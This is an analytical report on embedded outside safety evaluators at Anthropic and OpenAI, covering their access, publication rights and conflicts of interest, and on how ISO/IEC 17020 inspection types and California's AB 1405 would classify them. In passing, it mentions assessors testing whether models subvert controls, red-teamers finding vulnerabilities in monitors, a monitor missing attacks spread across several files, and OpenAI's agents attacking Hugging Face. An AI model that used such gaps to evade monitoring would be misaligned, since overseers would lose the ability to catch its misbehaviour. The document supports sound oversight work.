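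In a larger project in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (making models do what people intend).

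Anthropic withholds three kinds of information from evaluators: customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them after an internal review if the stakes justify it. The METR team has signed binding agreements and works behind an information barrier within METR, so even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work.

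METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text, so readers would know about the disagreement but not who is right.

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

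METR published two further reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The second covers Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. It raised concerns in the field about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI without human help, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

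### SecureBio, Accenture and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic does not give every evaluator METR's rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR was alone in the highest when Anthropic announced them:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
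| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier |

New evaluators generally start in a low tier, so that Anthropic can see whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio, which is in the first tier, published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. For now, SecureBio could publish an unfavourable review only if Anthropic agreed.

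Accenture, by contrast, is paid by Anthropic, which named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work, which includes simulated attacks, tests of safeguards and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds.

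Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners through a joint group, which has promoted the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies since December 2025. Accenture therefore earns money from the commercial success of the models that Faculty evaluates. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not address it, and Anthropic did not respond. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

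According to the September announcement, Accenture's evaluators would get employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked and which the chipmaker Nvidia has bought.

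### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took longer to name its evaluators. In September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its protocols for them cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

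Apollo has the largest team, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If all six work full time, they will spend roughly 500 working days there in total, compared with the 18 for the Hugging Face report.

OpenAI gives Apollo relevant code, data and training results, and lets it query unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak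 to, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how this affects its findings. A stricter rule, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, covers what employees say in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report.

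Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the most detailed public terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, during which Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Neither Transluce nor its staff take payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

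OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If it found a serious problem in one of those models, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

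OpenAI intends to have METR carry out two assessments. The first would examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR would set its own priorities, but within the run and the access that OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October. The second would test the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. A METR employee and a Redwood employee had already spent three weeks attacking those systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

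Goodfire's work looks more like help for OpenAI than a check on it. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own software to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

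Several researchers complained that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

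OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and the work itself, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

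### Disputes over publication and contact with evaluators

The terms on publication were contentious before either company announced them. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared published findings might reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings with the laboratories said disputes and redactions arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence of risk.

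The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. For its part, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Another person told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day.

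In the autumn, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with assessors, it dismissed three employees for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

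OpenAI disputed that characterisation, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and that close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work. Neither side's statements to CNBC identify the information involved, so they do not show whether the employees broke an ordinary confidentiality rule or told evaluators something they needed to know.

Under the contracts that followed, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore cannot discuss a concern about a model with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI finding out.

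### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Other ties to the developer | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Developer | Developer | Employment | Internal systems and staff | Developer decides |
| Commercial evaluator hired for one test | Developer | Developer | Possible repeat business | Often a final or near-final model, for a short time | Depends on the contract; OpenAI's 2025 terms required approval for results from before release |
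| US and UK government institutes | Government | Government runs the institute; developer agrees to the test | Unclear | Depends on the developer's agreement | Unclear; OpenAI reports some outside findings itself |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and hardware | Anthropic | Earlier reviews, free use of models, some personal relationships | Close to an employee's, except customer data, legal material and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may contest publicly |
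| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | Pilot review of an earlier report | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools | Employee-like as first announced; more limited so far | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI provides tools and computing | OpenAI | Earlier joint research and single tests | Agreed claims, models, periods and employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions and must confirm some statements by employees |
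| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | Hugging Face report, earlier tests, free use of models | Largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI, which approves each person | Larger assessment planned for 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Own report, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
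| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Internal models and training runs | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

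## Whether the inspection body types fit AI evaluators

Annex A of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 could sort the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI into Type A and Type non-A. But it covers only inspection, and much of AI evaluators' work looks more like laboratory testing.

### Testing or inspection

Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, while inspection judges an item against requirements. An evaluator who gives a model 500 biology questions and reports that it answered 62% correctly has tested it. Concluding that the model cannot give substantial help with biological weapons is inspection, because the evaluator must judge whether the evidence is good enough.

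Inspection and laboratory testing overlap. An inspector's contract may ask for an examination without a verdict, according to NIST's lexicon entry *inspection*. Laboratories also draw pass-or-fail conclusions from their measurements, according to *ISO 17025 vers. ISO 17020*, ISSS's summary of a discussion among sports surface specialists. A2LA leaves forensic organisations to decide whether ISO/IEC 17025, ISO/IEC 17020 or both suit their work.

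The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes five ways for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. The Forum leaves for a later publication how these match conformity assessment terms, so the last column below applies the ISO definitions to the Forum's descriptions.

| Kind of assessment | What the evaluator does | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Reruns the developer's tests | Testing |
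| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the dangerous capability or only general knowledge | Inspection |
| Holistic review | Traces the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Inspection |
| Open-ended assessment | Applies the evaluator's own methods | Testing if it follows a set procedure, inspection if it ends in a judgement |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the safeguards | Mostly inspection, since the outcome depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity |

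If model evaluation counts as testing, ISO/IEC 17025 applies, and it has no independence types. A developer's own evaluation team and a company that sells the developer training data could both be accredited as laboratories, provided each managed its risks to impartiality. Readers could not tell from the type of accreditation that either had ties to the developer.

If AI evaluation is inspection, each evaluator has to meet the requirements for Type A or non-A. The rule on inspectors' pay also applies, and nobody may inspect a model they helped to build unless a scheme explicitly allows it.

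An evaluator that would be classed as a non-A inspection body could therefore avoid that label by seeking accreditation as a laboratory. A regulator that wants the type label has to specify ISO/IEC 17020.

Inspection is the better description of what embedded evaluators do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines such auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, which is close to the ISO definition of inspection. ISO/IEC's final draft also lets inspectors use test results as an input.

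### What the evaluator inspects, and against what

The final draft defines an item to include a product, process, service or facility, or the design of one. The item an AI evaluator inspects could therefore be a model, a training run, a monitoring system or a developer's process for assessing risk.

Requirements are harder to find. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that every time, she has to work out with the client what "good" means. ISO/IEC permits this, since a specification can include the client's own requirements. So a Type A body could inspect a model against its developer's safety framework, in which the developer has set the pass mark.

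The choice of inspected item affects a body's type because, on ILAC's reading, the bans cover the items listed in the body's scope of accreditation. If the listed item is "frontier AI models", a Type A body may not help to make such models. If it is "developers' risk reports", a company that sells training data could argue that it qualifies as Type A because it has never written a risk report. An assessor should reject this argument, because the report is about the model and the company earns money from helping to make the model. But Annex A has no rule on how to name the item. In the cases below, the item is the model and its safeguards.

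### Using the models one inspects

A Type A body may not use the item it inspects or similar competitive items. Taken literally, this would exclude almost all AI evaluators, since they use the models they evaluate, or competing models, to write code and sort transcripts.

A note in the 2012 edition allowed use that was necessary for the inspection body's operations. In 2024 EA considered an organisation that inspected clean rooms and also owned some, which it used to sell sterilisation and testing services. EA refused it Type A for clean rooms, because the inspection body did not need those rooms for its own operations. (The question had quoted a wider note, covering the needs of other parts of the same legal entity. EA relied on the narrower one without explaining the difference.)

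If the exception survives in the new edition, an evaluator may, on EA's reading, use Claude to sort transcripts from an evaluation of Claude. A company with another division that sells software built on Claude probably does not qualify.

The exception suits lifts better than AI models, because an inspector who rides the lift in her office does not use it to write her report. A model that analyses evidence about itself can affect the result, so an evaluator should treat this use as a threat to impartiality even where the exception allows it. The new edition also requires an inspection body to ensure that any technology it uses, including artificial intelligence, is suitable.

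### Five evaluators and the 2026 questions

The table applies the decision procedure for the 2026 edition to five kinds of evaluator, assuming the exception for ordinary use still holds. "Disputed" marks a step on which competent assessors could disagree.

| Question | Embedded nonprofit | Consultancy with other business | Seller of training data | Government institute | Developer's own team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
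| 1. Does the body or its staff design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain such models? | No, unless it advises on fixes (disputed) | No, if the unit only evaluates | Yes, if data is part of a model (disputed) | No | Often |
| 2. Does the rest of its legal entity? | No | Yes, if the other business is in the same company | Yes, on the same view of data | Disputed | Yes |
| 3. Does it have a link to a separate company that does? | Yes, if the access contract counts (disputed) | Yes, if the other business is in a sister company | Yes, through its sales contracts | As for the nonprofit | Not needed |
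| 4. Could the link influence the outcome? | Disputed | Yes, unless the owner gives up all influence | Probably | Disputed | Not needed |
| 5. Is it otherwise independent of the parties? | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed if its ministry buys or regulates AI | No |
| 6. Does the legal entity adequately segregate inspection? | Easily, if it does little else | Possible | Possible | Probably | Disputed |
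| 7. Does anyone inspect a model they worked on? | Only if they designed a fix | Avoidable | Hard to avoid in a small company | No | Common unless the developer forbids it |
| Result | Type A or non-A | Non-A | Non-A, or neither if staff do both jobs | Type A or non-A | Non-A, or neither if staff do both jobs |

### The embedded nonprofit

Six people from a nonprofit, paid by its donors, work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops. Using these offices and laptops does not disqualify the nonprofit from Type A, because a note in the standard lets inspection bodies borrow facilities and equipment, even from the manufacturer. The inspection body remains responsible for the equipment, and EA added in 2021 that the body must be able to prove that a client's measuring equipment is fit for use. By the same logic, an evaluator who relies on the developer's logs needs some evidence that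 the logs are complete.

Who supervises the six evaluators day to day matters more than whose desks they use. EA accepts inspectors hired through another company only if they work under the inspection body's own management system. If a manager at the developer sets the evaluators' tasks and priorities, the evaluators are working as the developer's staff, whoever pays them.

The nonprofit could qualify as a Type A body if it takes no part in design and the access contract gives the developer no control over the nonprofit's findings, but both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

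### The consultancy with other business at the developer

A consultancy might evaluate a developer's models for a fee while another of its divisions helps large companies adopt them, much as Accenture helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. If both divisions belong to one company, the consultancy's inspection body type depends on whether the second division supplies or installs the models. The consultancy could argue that the developer hosts the model and the division only gives advice. ILAC largely rules out this argument by counting consultancy on supply, installation or use as a conflicting activity.

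Doing the two jobs at different times does not make a body Type A either. In 2014 EA considered an organisation that finished inspecting each gas cylinder before filling and supplying it. The organisation could not be Type A because it had an interest in a positive result.

Moving the evaluators into a subsidiary would probably not help, because a parent that appoints the subsidiary's directors and earns money from the model's success would struggle to show that it has no influence. The consultancy is therefore non-A, and would be even if it evaluated the model for free.

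### The evaluator that sells training data

A commercial evaluator sells a developer training data and reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training a model. Whether this counts as making or supplying the model is open to dispute, because the developer does the training. A close precedent is EA's 2015 answer about a company that made electrical switchboards and inspected electrical installations. Another company built the installations, but EA treated the switchboards as part of the inspected item and refused the company that made them Type A status.

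An evaluator that provides the tasks that shape a model's behaviour has contributed to the model's design, which Annex A also bars. This applies even if training data is less like a switchboard, which remains in the building, than a mould, which shapes a product without becoming part of it.

The evaluator also cannot solve the problem by evaluating only developers that have never bought its data. In 2016, EA rejected a similar plan from a company that adjusted and balanced customers' air systems and promised not to inspect cleanrooms for those same customers. The 2026 wording on similar competitive items leads to the same result.

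The evaluator is therefore a non-Type A body at best. It would also have to prevent anyone who built an environment from inspecting a model trained in it, which is difficult if the same five engineers know how to do both. Its training tasks may also resemble its tests, so its customers' models could do well on those tests for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The government institute

A government institute pays its staff from taxes and sells nothing, but it could still fail Type A because of question 2. ISO/IEC's final draft says that a governmental inspection body is a legal entity by virtue of its governmental status, but doesn't specify whether that entity is the institute, its ministry or the whole state. If it is the whole state, it includes other ministries that almost certainly buy and use the models. The wider note quoted in the clean room question would excuse this, but EA's narrow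 reading might not.

Question 5 raises a similar problem, because NATA counts purchasers and regulators among the parties involved. An institute inside a ministry that regulates AI, or buys it for the civil service, may not qualify.

The institute might therefore not qualify as Type A because a tax office uses a chatbot, while a company that earns 70% of its revenue from evaluating one developer's models does qualify. A sensible assessor would probably treat the institute as a separate entity, particularly if it has its own budget and no role in procurement.

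### The developer's own team

The developer's evaluation team belongs to a company that designs models, so it is non-A. The company still has to segregate evaluation from product work, and an assessor could reasonably ask who sets the evaluation manager's bonus and whether that bonus depends on the release date.

The same-person rule is a bigger obstacle. If one researcher designs a safeguard and then tests whether it works, the team meets neither set of requirements unless a scheme makes an exception.

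The old Type B would have fit most such teams poorly, because it banned using the items inspected and employees of an AI developer are likely to use its models every day.

### Evaluators that serve rival developers

The rule on similar competitive items bars an evaluator from designing, making or supplying models that compete with those it inspects, but not from inspecting both Claude and GPT models. Working for several developers may even make the evaluator more independent, because losing one client would matter less.

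Under the rule, an evaluator that does design work for one developer cannot be Type A for any developer. For example, an evaluator that helps OpenAI design a safeguard cannot be Type A for Anthropic's models, because the two companies compete in the same market.

Evaluators sometimes train small models for research, but these would hardly count as similar competitive items if nobody sells them. A monitoring system would be more likely to count if an evaluator began selling it while inspecting developers' monitoring systems.

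The ban also covers freelancers, whom EA treats as the inspection body's own personnel. An inspection body would therefore lose its Type A status if one of its freelance evaluators spent one day a week designing safeguards for another developer. EA sets no fixed waiting period for people who have left design work. Two years will sometimes be enough, and the inspection body has to show that the person is no longer involved.

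It is less clear whether the list of barred activities covers an evaluator who owns shares in OpenAI and inspects Anthropic's models, because owning shares in OpenAI is not the same as owning its models. An assessor would have to rely on the broader ban on activities that can conflict with independence of judgement, or on the general duty to treat threats to impartiality.

### Advice on fixes

Developers want evaluators to help them improve. The Frontier Model Forum lists actionable recommendations among the features of an effective assessment and considers methodology reviews most valuable while the developer can still refine the design. But a body that consults on design can lose its Type A status. The 2012 edition did allow a Type A body to exchange technical information with its client, such as an explanation of its findings.

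Suppose an evaluator attacks a system that monitors a model for misbehaviour:

| What the evaluator tells the developer | Effect on Type A |
|---|---|
| "The monitor missed 14 of 100 attacks." | None, because this is a finding |
| "It misses attacks that the model spreads over several files." | None, because this explains the finding |
| "You should check several files together." | Disputed |
| Writes the code for the new check | Loses Type A |

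A certifier has the same problem when its engineer suggests a softer spring for a lift's safety gear. Unlike a list of defects in a lift, though, an AI evaluator's findings can themselves become part of the next version, because the developer can train a model or a monitor on the evaluator's 14 successful attacks the same afternoon.

Treating every such report as design work would be unreasonable, because an evaluator could then never explain a failure without losing its Type A status. But the evaluator cannot judge the new version with the same attacks, because the developer has already seen them. It needs a second set that it has kept secret.

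A strict ban also has a drawback for safety, because the people who have just broken a monitor often know best how to repair it. An evaluator could keep Type A status and leave the repair to others, which is better when the evaluation is supposed to reassure the public. It could instead accept non-A status and have different people advise and inspect, which is better when the developer mainly wants help.

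### Control through access, redaction and selection

An access contract could be a link that Annex A forbids if it lets the developer influence the outcome of an inspection. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, so the contract's terms should be examined closely.

Choosing the evaluator does not by itself create such a link, since almost every client chooses its inspector. Other powers come closer to creating one, and the last column lists suggested control measures for them.

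| Developer's power | How it could influence the outcome | Possible control measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each member of the team | The developer could exclude a critical expert | Refuse people only on stated security grounds, and let the evaluator name the replacement |
| Choose the models, periods and employees that the evaluator sees | The problem may lie outside the selection | Let the evaluator choose part of the sample without giving notice |
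| Withhold information | The evaluator may miss decisive evidence | Publish a list of refused requests |
| End the arrangement early | The evaluator may soften a finding in order to stay | Agree on a fixed term and a public explanation if it ends early |
| Redact the report | Readers may not learn what the evaluator found | Let the evaluator object publicly |

OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team resembles NATA's example of influence over which inspector goes to a particular job. OpenAI could compare this right to a refinery's control over who enters its site. That comparison holds if OpenAI refuses people only for reasons of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, but not if it can refuse someone for their past criticism.

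Limits on access raise a similar question. A lift owner who keeps the machine room locked prevents a complete inspection but does not control the inspector. Under ISO/IEC's final draft, an inspection body must tell the client if a requested inspection is inappropriate, and changes the client requests must not affect the validity of the results. An evaluator that loses a day of a five-day test must therefore narrow its conclusion or decline the work. If it does either, the developer has limited the evaluation without dictating its result.

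Redaction probably does not affect an inspection body's type. Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body may publish what it learns only if the client agrees, the client has already published it, or the law requires it. Lift inspectors, for example, report to the lift's owner rather than to the public. An AI evaluator whose client can block every publication could therefore be Type A, even though the public would learn nothing from its work. METR's right to publish about its work at Anthropic goes well beyond what ISO/IEC 17020 gives any inspection body.

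### Fees, free computing and donations

An evaluator's type does not depend on the size of its fees or on who its client is, although ISO/IEC 17020 lets someone other than the item's provider request the inspection. If an insurer or a government hired and paid the evaluator, the developer could no longer reward it with repeat business, but the evaluator's type would stay the same.

Annex A applies even less directly to donations. Its four kinds of link concern companies that design, make or maintain the inspected item. A foundation that holds shares in a developer is not such a company, so it could provide 60% of a nonprofit evaluator's budget without creating a link.

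An assessor could still point out that ISO/IEC 17000 lists investors among first parties, and argue that the nonprofit is not independent of this investor. The nonprofit could reply that a donor with no say in its evaluations does not control it. That reply has some merit, but a donor can influence evaluations without giving orders if the nonprofit's staff know what would upset them.

### A risk register for the embedded nonprofit

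Whatever its type, the nonprofit has to identify and treat threats to its impartiality. ILAC's optional format groups these threats by whether they come from the body's activities, its relationships or its staff's relationships. For each situation, it has columns for the risk, the control measure and its monitoring, and the document that contains the measure. The register below replaces the document column with one for the risk that remains after treatment.

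| Situation | Threat | Treatment and monitoring | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities: evaluators suggest fixes | Self-review at the next evaluation | Report and explain findings only; a colleague checks each report for design advice | Casual advice in conversation |
| Activities: the developer's model analyses evidence about itself | The model may overlook its own failures | People reread a random sample; another developer's model repeats the analysis | Errors that both models make |
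| Relationships: the developer can end access | Self-interest in softening a finding | Fixed term; salaries guaranteed for a year if access ends; a board member compares drafts from before and after the developer's comments | Future access still depends on the developer |
| Relationships: the developer provides free computing | Self-interest | Record the market value every quarter; pay for public models | Unreleased models have only one source |
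| Relationships: a large donor owns shares in a developer | Self-interest or intimidation | Ask donors about their holdings every year; cap each donor's share of income; show donors no drafts | Holdings can change between declarations |
| Staff: an evaluator's partner works at the developer | Familiarity and self-interest | Yearly declarations; the evaluator does no work on that developer | Friendships that nobody declares |
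| Staff: evaluators spend months in the developer's office | Familiarity, and hope of a job | Replace people after six months; no job talks during the project or for a year afterwards | New people need weeks to learn the systems |

Family ties may also affect an inspection body's type. EA thinks that a family relationship involving the body's owner probably lets someone influence an inspection, though assessors must judge each case. A nonprofit has no owner, so its director and board members are the closest equivalents.

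The developer's power to end access is the most serious remaining threat to the nonprofit's impartiality. The nonprofit cannot eliminate this threat, because only the developer has the models. Under the 2026 wording, the nonprofit has to reduce the threat until it no longer compromises impartiality.

An assessor can compare the drafts from before and after the developer's comments to see what the evaluators changed. Suppose the developer comments on 40 passages and the evaluators soften 30 of them. If 25 of those changes correct factual errors, the evaluators still have to explain the other five. The comparison cannot reveal a criticism that the evaluators never wrote down because they expected the developer to object.

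### The case for using the types

Any evaluator can currently call itself independent. Fathom finds that the field has no shared definition of independence and that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies whose systems they might evaluate. Annex A would provide a definition, and an assessor could check most of it against company records, contracts and staff lists. The consultancy and the seller of training data could not obtain the label given to an evaluator that has no such ties, however they advertised themselves.

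The types would also label in-house work accurately. A "Non-A" team is part of the developer but may still be competent and properly managed. To qualify for the label, the developer would have to separate evaluation from product decisions and stop people from inspecting their own safeguards. This would be an improvement for any company that does neither.

Critics can reply that non-A is too broad because it puts the developer's own team in the same category as a government institute whose ministry uses a chatbot. Evaluators could solve this by stating why they are non-A beside the label, although Annex A does not require them to.

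### The case against

The best argument against the types is that AI evaluators depend on developers mainly for access and revenue, while Annex A mostly concerns ownership and side businesses. A lift inspector can see the whole machine, but an unreleased model runs on the developer's computers, so the evaluator sees only what the developer allows. Two evaluators could both be labelled Type A even if one had four days with a nearly finished model and the other had months of employee-like access. Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance that depend partly on how far auditors have to rely on the company's own statements, which is much closer to what a reader needs to know.

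Revenue is the other half of the argument, since none of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest would have altered their type.

Defenders of the inspection body types can answer that Annex A bars "any means" by which a developer could influence an inspection, and that the general duty to treat threats covers everything else. But if "any means" includes control over access, no embedded evaluator can be Type A, and the label no longer distinguishes a donor-funded nonprofit from the developer's own staff. If it excludes such control, the Type A criteria omit the most important dependence, which is the evaluator's reliance on the developer for access. Assessors could look for a middle position contract by contract, but they would often reach different ones.

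This problem is a good reason not to rely on the type alone, but the type can still be useful. An inspection scheme for AI evaluators could require Type A for evaluations that a developer cites publicly when it releases a model, and accept non-A for internal work. It could also require every evaluator to publish the access it requested, the requests the developer refused, and the share of its income and computing that came from developers.

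## Independence rules written for AI evaluators, compared with the ISO requirements

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how independent the auditors must be. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

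### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an outsider who checks whether a developer follows its framework is probably conducting a covered audit. But much of frontier evaluation falls outside the definition. For example, asking a model 500 biology questions and reporting the score probably isn't a covered audit unless the developer needs that test to comply with the law.

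From 2029 nobody may conduct a covered audit without registering, but the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Read literally, this would prevent a developer's in-house team from registering, and therefore from auditing its employer's controls, because the team doesn't act for a third party. The legislature can hardly have meant this, since companies have to check their own compliance.

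To register, an auditor gives California's Government Operations Agency its contact details, any accreditations it holds and its standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it applies. The law does not require the agency to examine the auditor first, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. An accreditation assessor, by contrast, reads job files and watches staff at work before a body is accredited. California relies mostly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

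The law gave the agency until January 2029 to open the register. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed nine days after the laws, brings the deadline forward to 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Mondaq gives the same date in one passage and 1 May 2027 in another. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

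### Barred interests, own work and former employees

In California, a registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. There is no alternative category for auditors that fail this test. A consultancy that helps companies adopt a developer's models can still inspect those models as a non-A body under ISO/IEC 17020, but it would probably have to turn down the audit in California.

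The agency also has less to prove than an accreditation assessor. It has to show only the effect one would reasonably expect the tie to have, whereas under EA's answer on missed risks, the assessor must prove an effect on impartiality.

Reasonable pay for the audit does not "by itself" count as a barred interest. An auditor that earns 70% of its income from one developer, or that fears losing free computing, has more at stake than a reasonable fee. The law sets no percentage, so the agency or a court would have to decide when dependence becomes too great.

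The law also forbids an auditor to evaluate anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer. This ban covers the whole firm, while the same-person rule for non-A inspection bodies lets one colleague inspect what another designed. Type A goes further than California in a different direction, because it also bars design work for the developer's competitors. The two systems can therefore reach opposite results for the same evaluator:

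| Evaluator | ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with free computing from the developer | Type A or non-A | Probably allowed, unless the computing would impair its objectivity |
| Consultancy that helps companies adopt the developer's models | Non-A, so it may inspect them | Probably barred |
| Seller of training data, auditing a customer | Non-A at best | Probably barred |
| The same seller, auditing a developer that has never bought its data | Still non-A | Probably allowed |
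| Developer's own team | Non-A, or neither type if people inspect their own work | Apparently unable to register |

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not assign anyone to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, the developer employed that person in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This rule covers everyone who performs the audit, whereas the waiting period in ISO/IEC 17065 covers only reviewers and decision-makers. But 12 months is half the two years that many certifiers use. After that period, AB 1405 does not expressly stop a former employee from auditing a safety framework they helped to write, because its ban on reviewing one's own work refers to the registered auditor, which is usually a firm. The same-person rule in ISO/IEC 17020 has no time limit.

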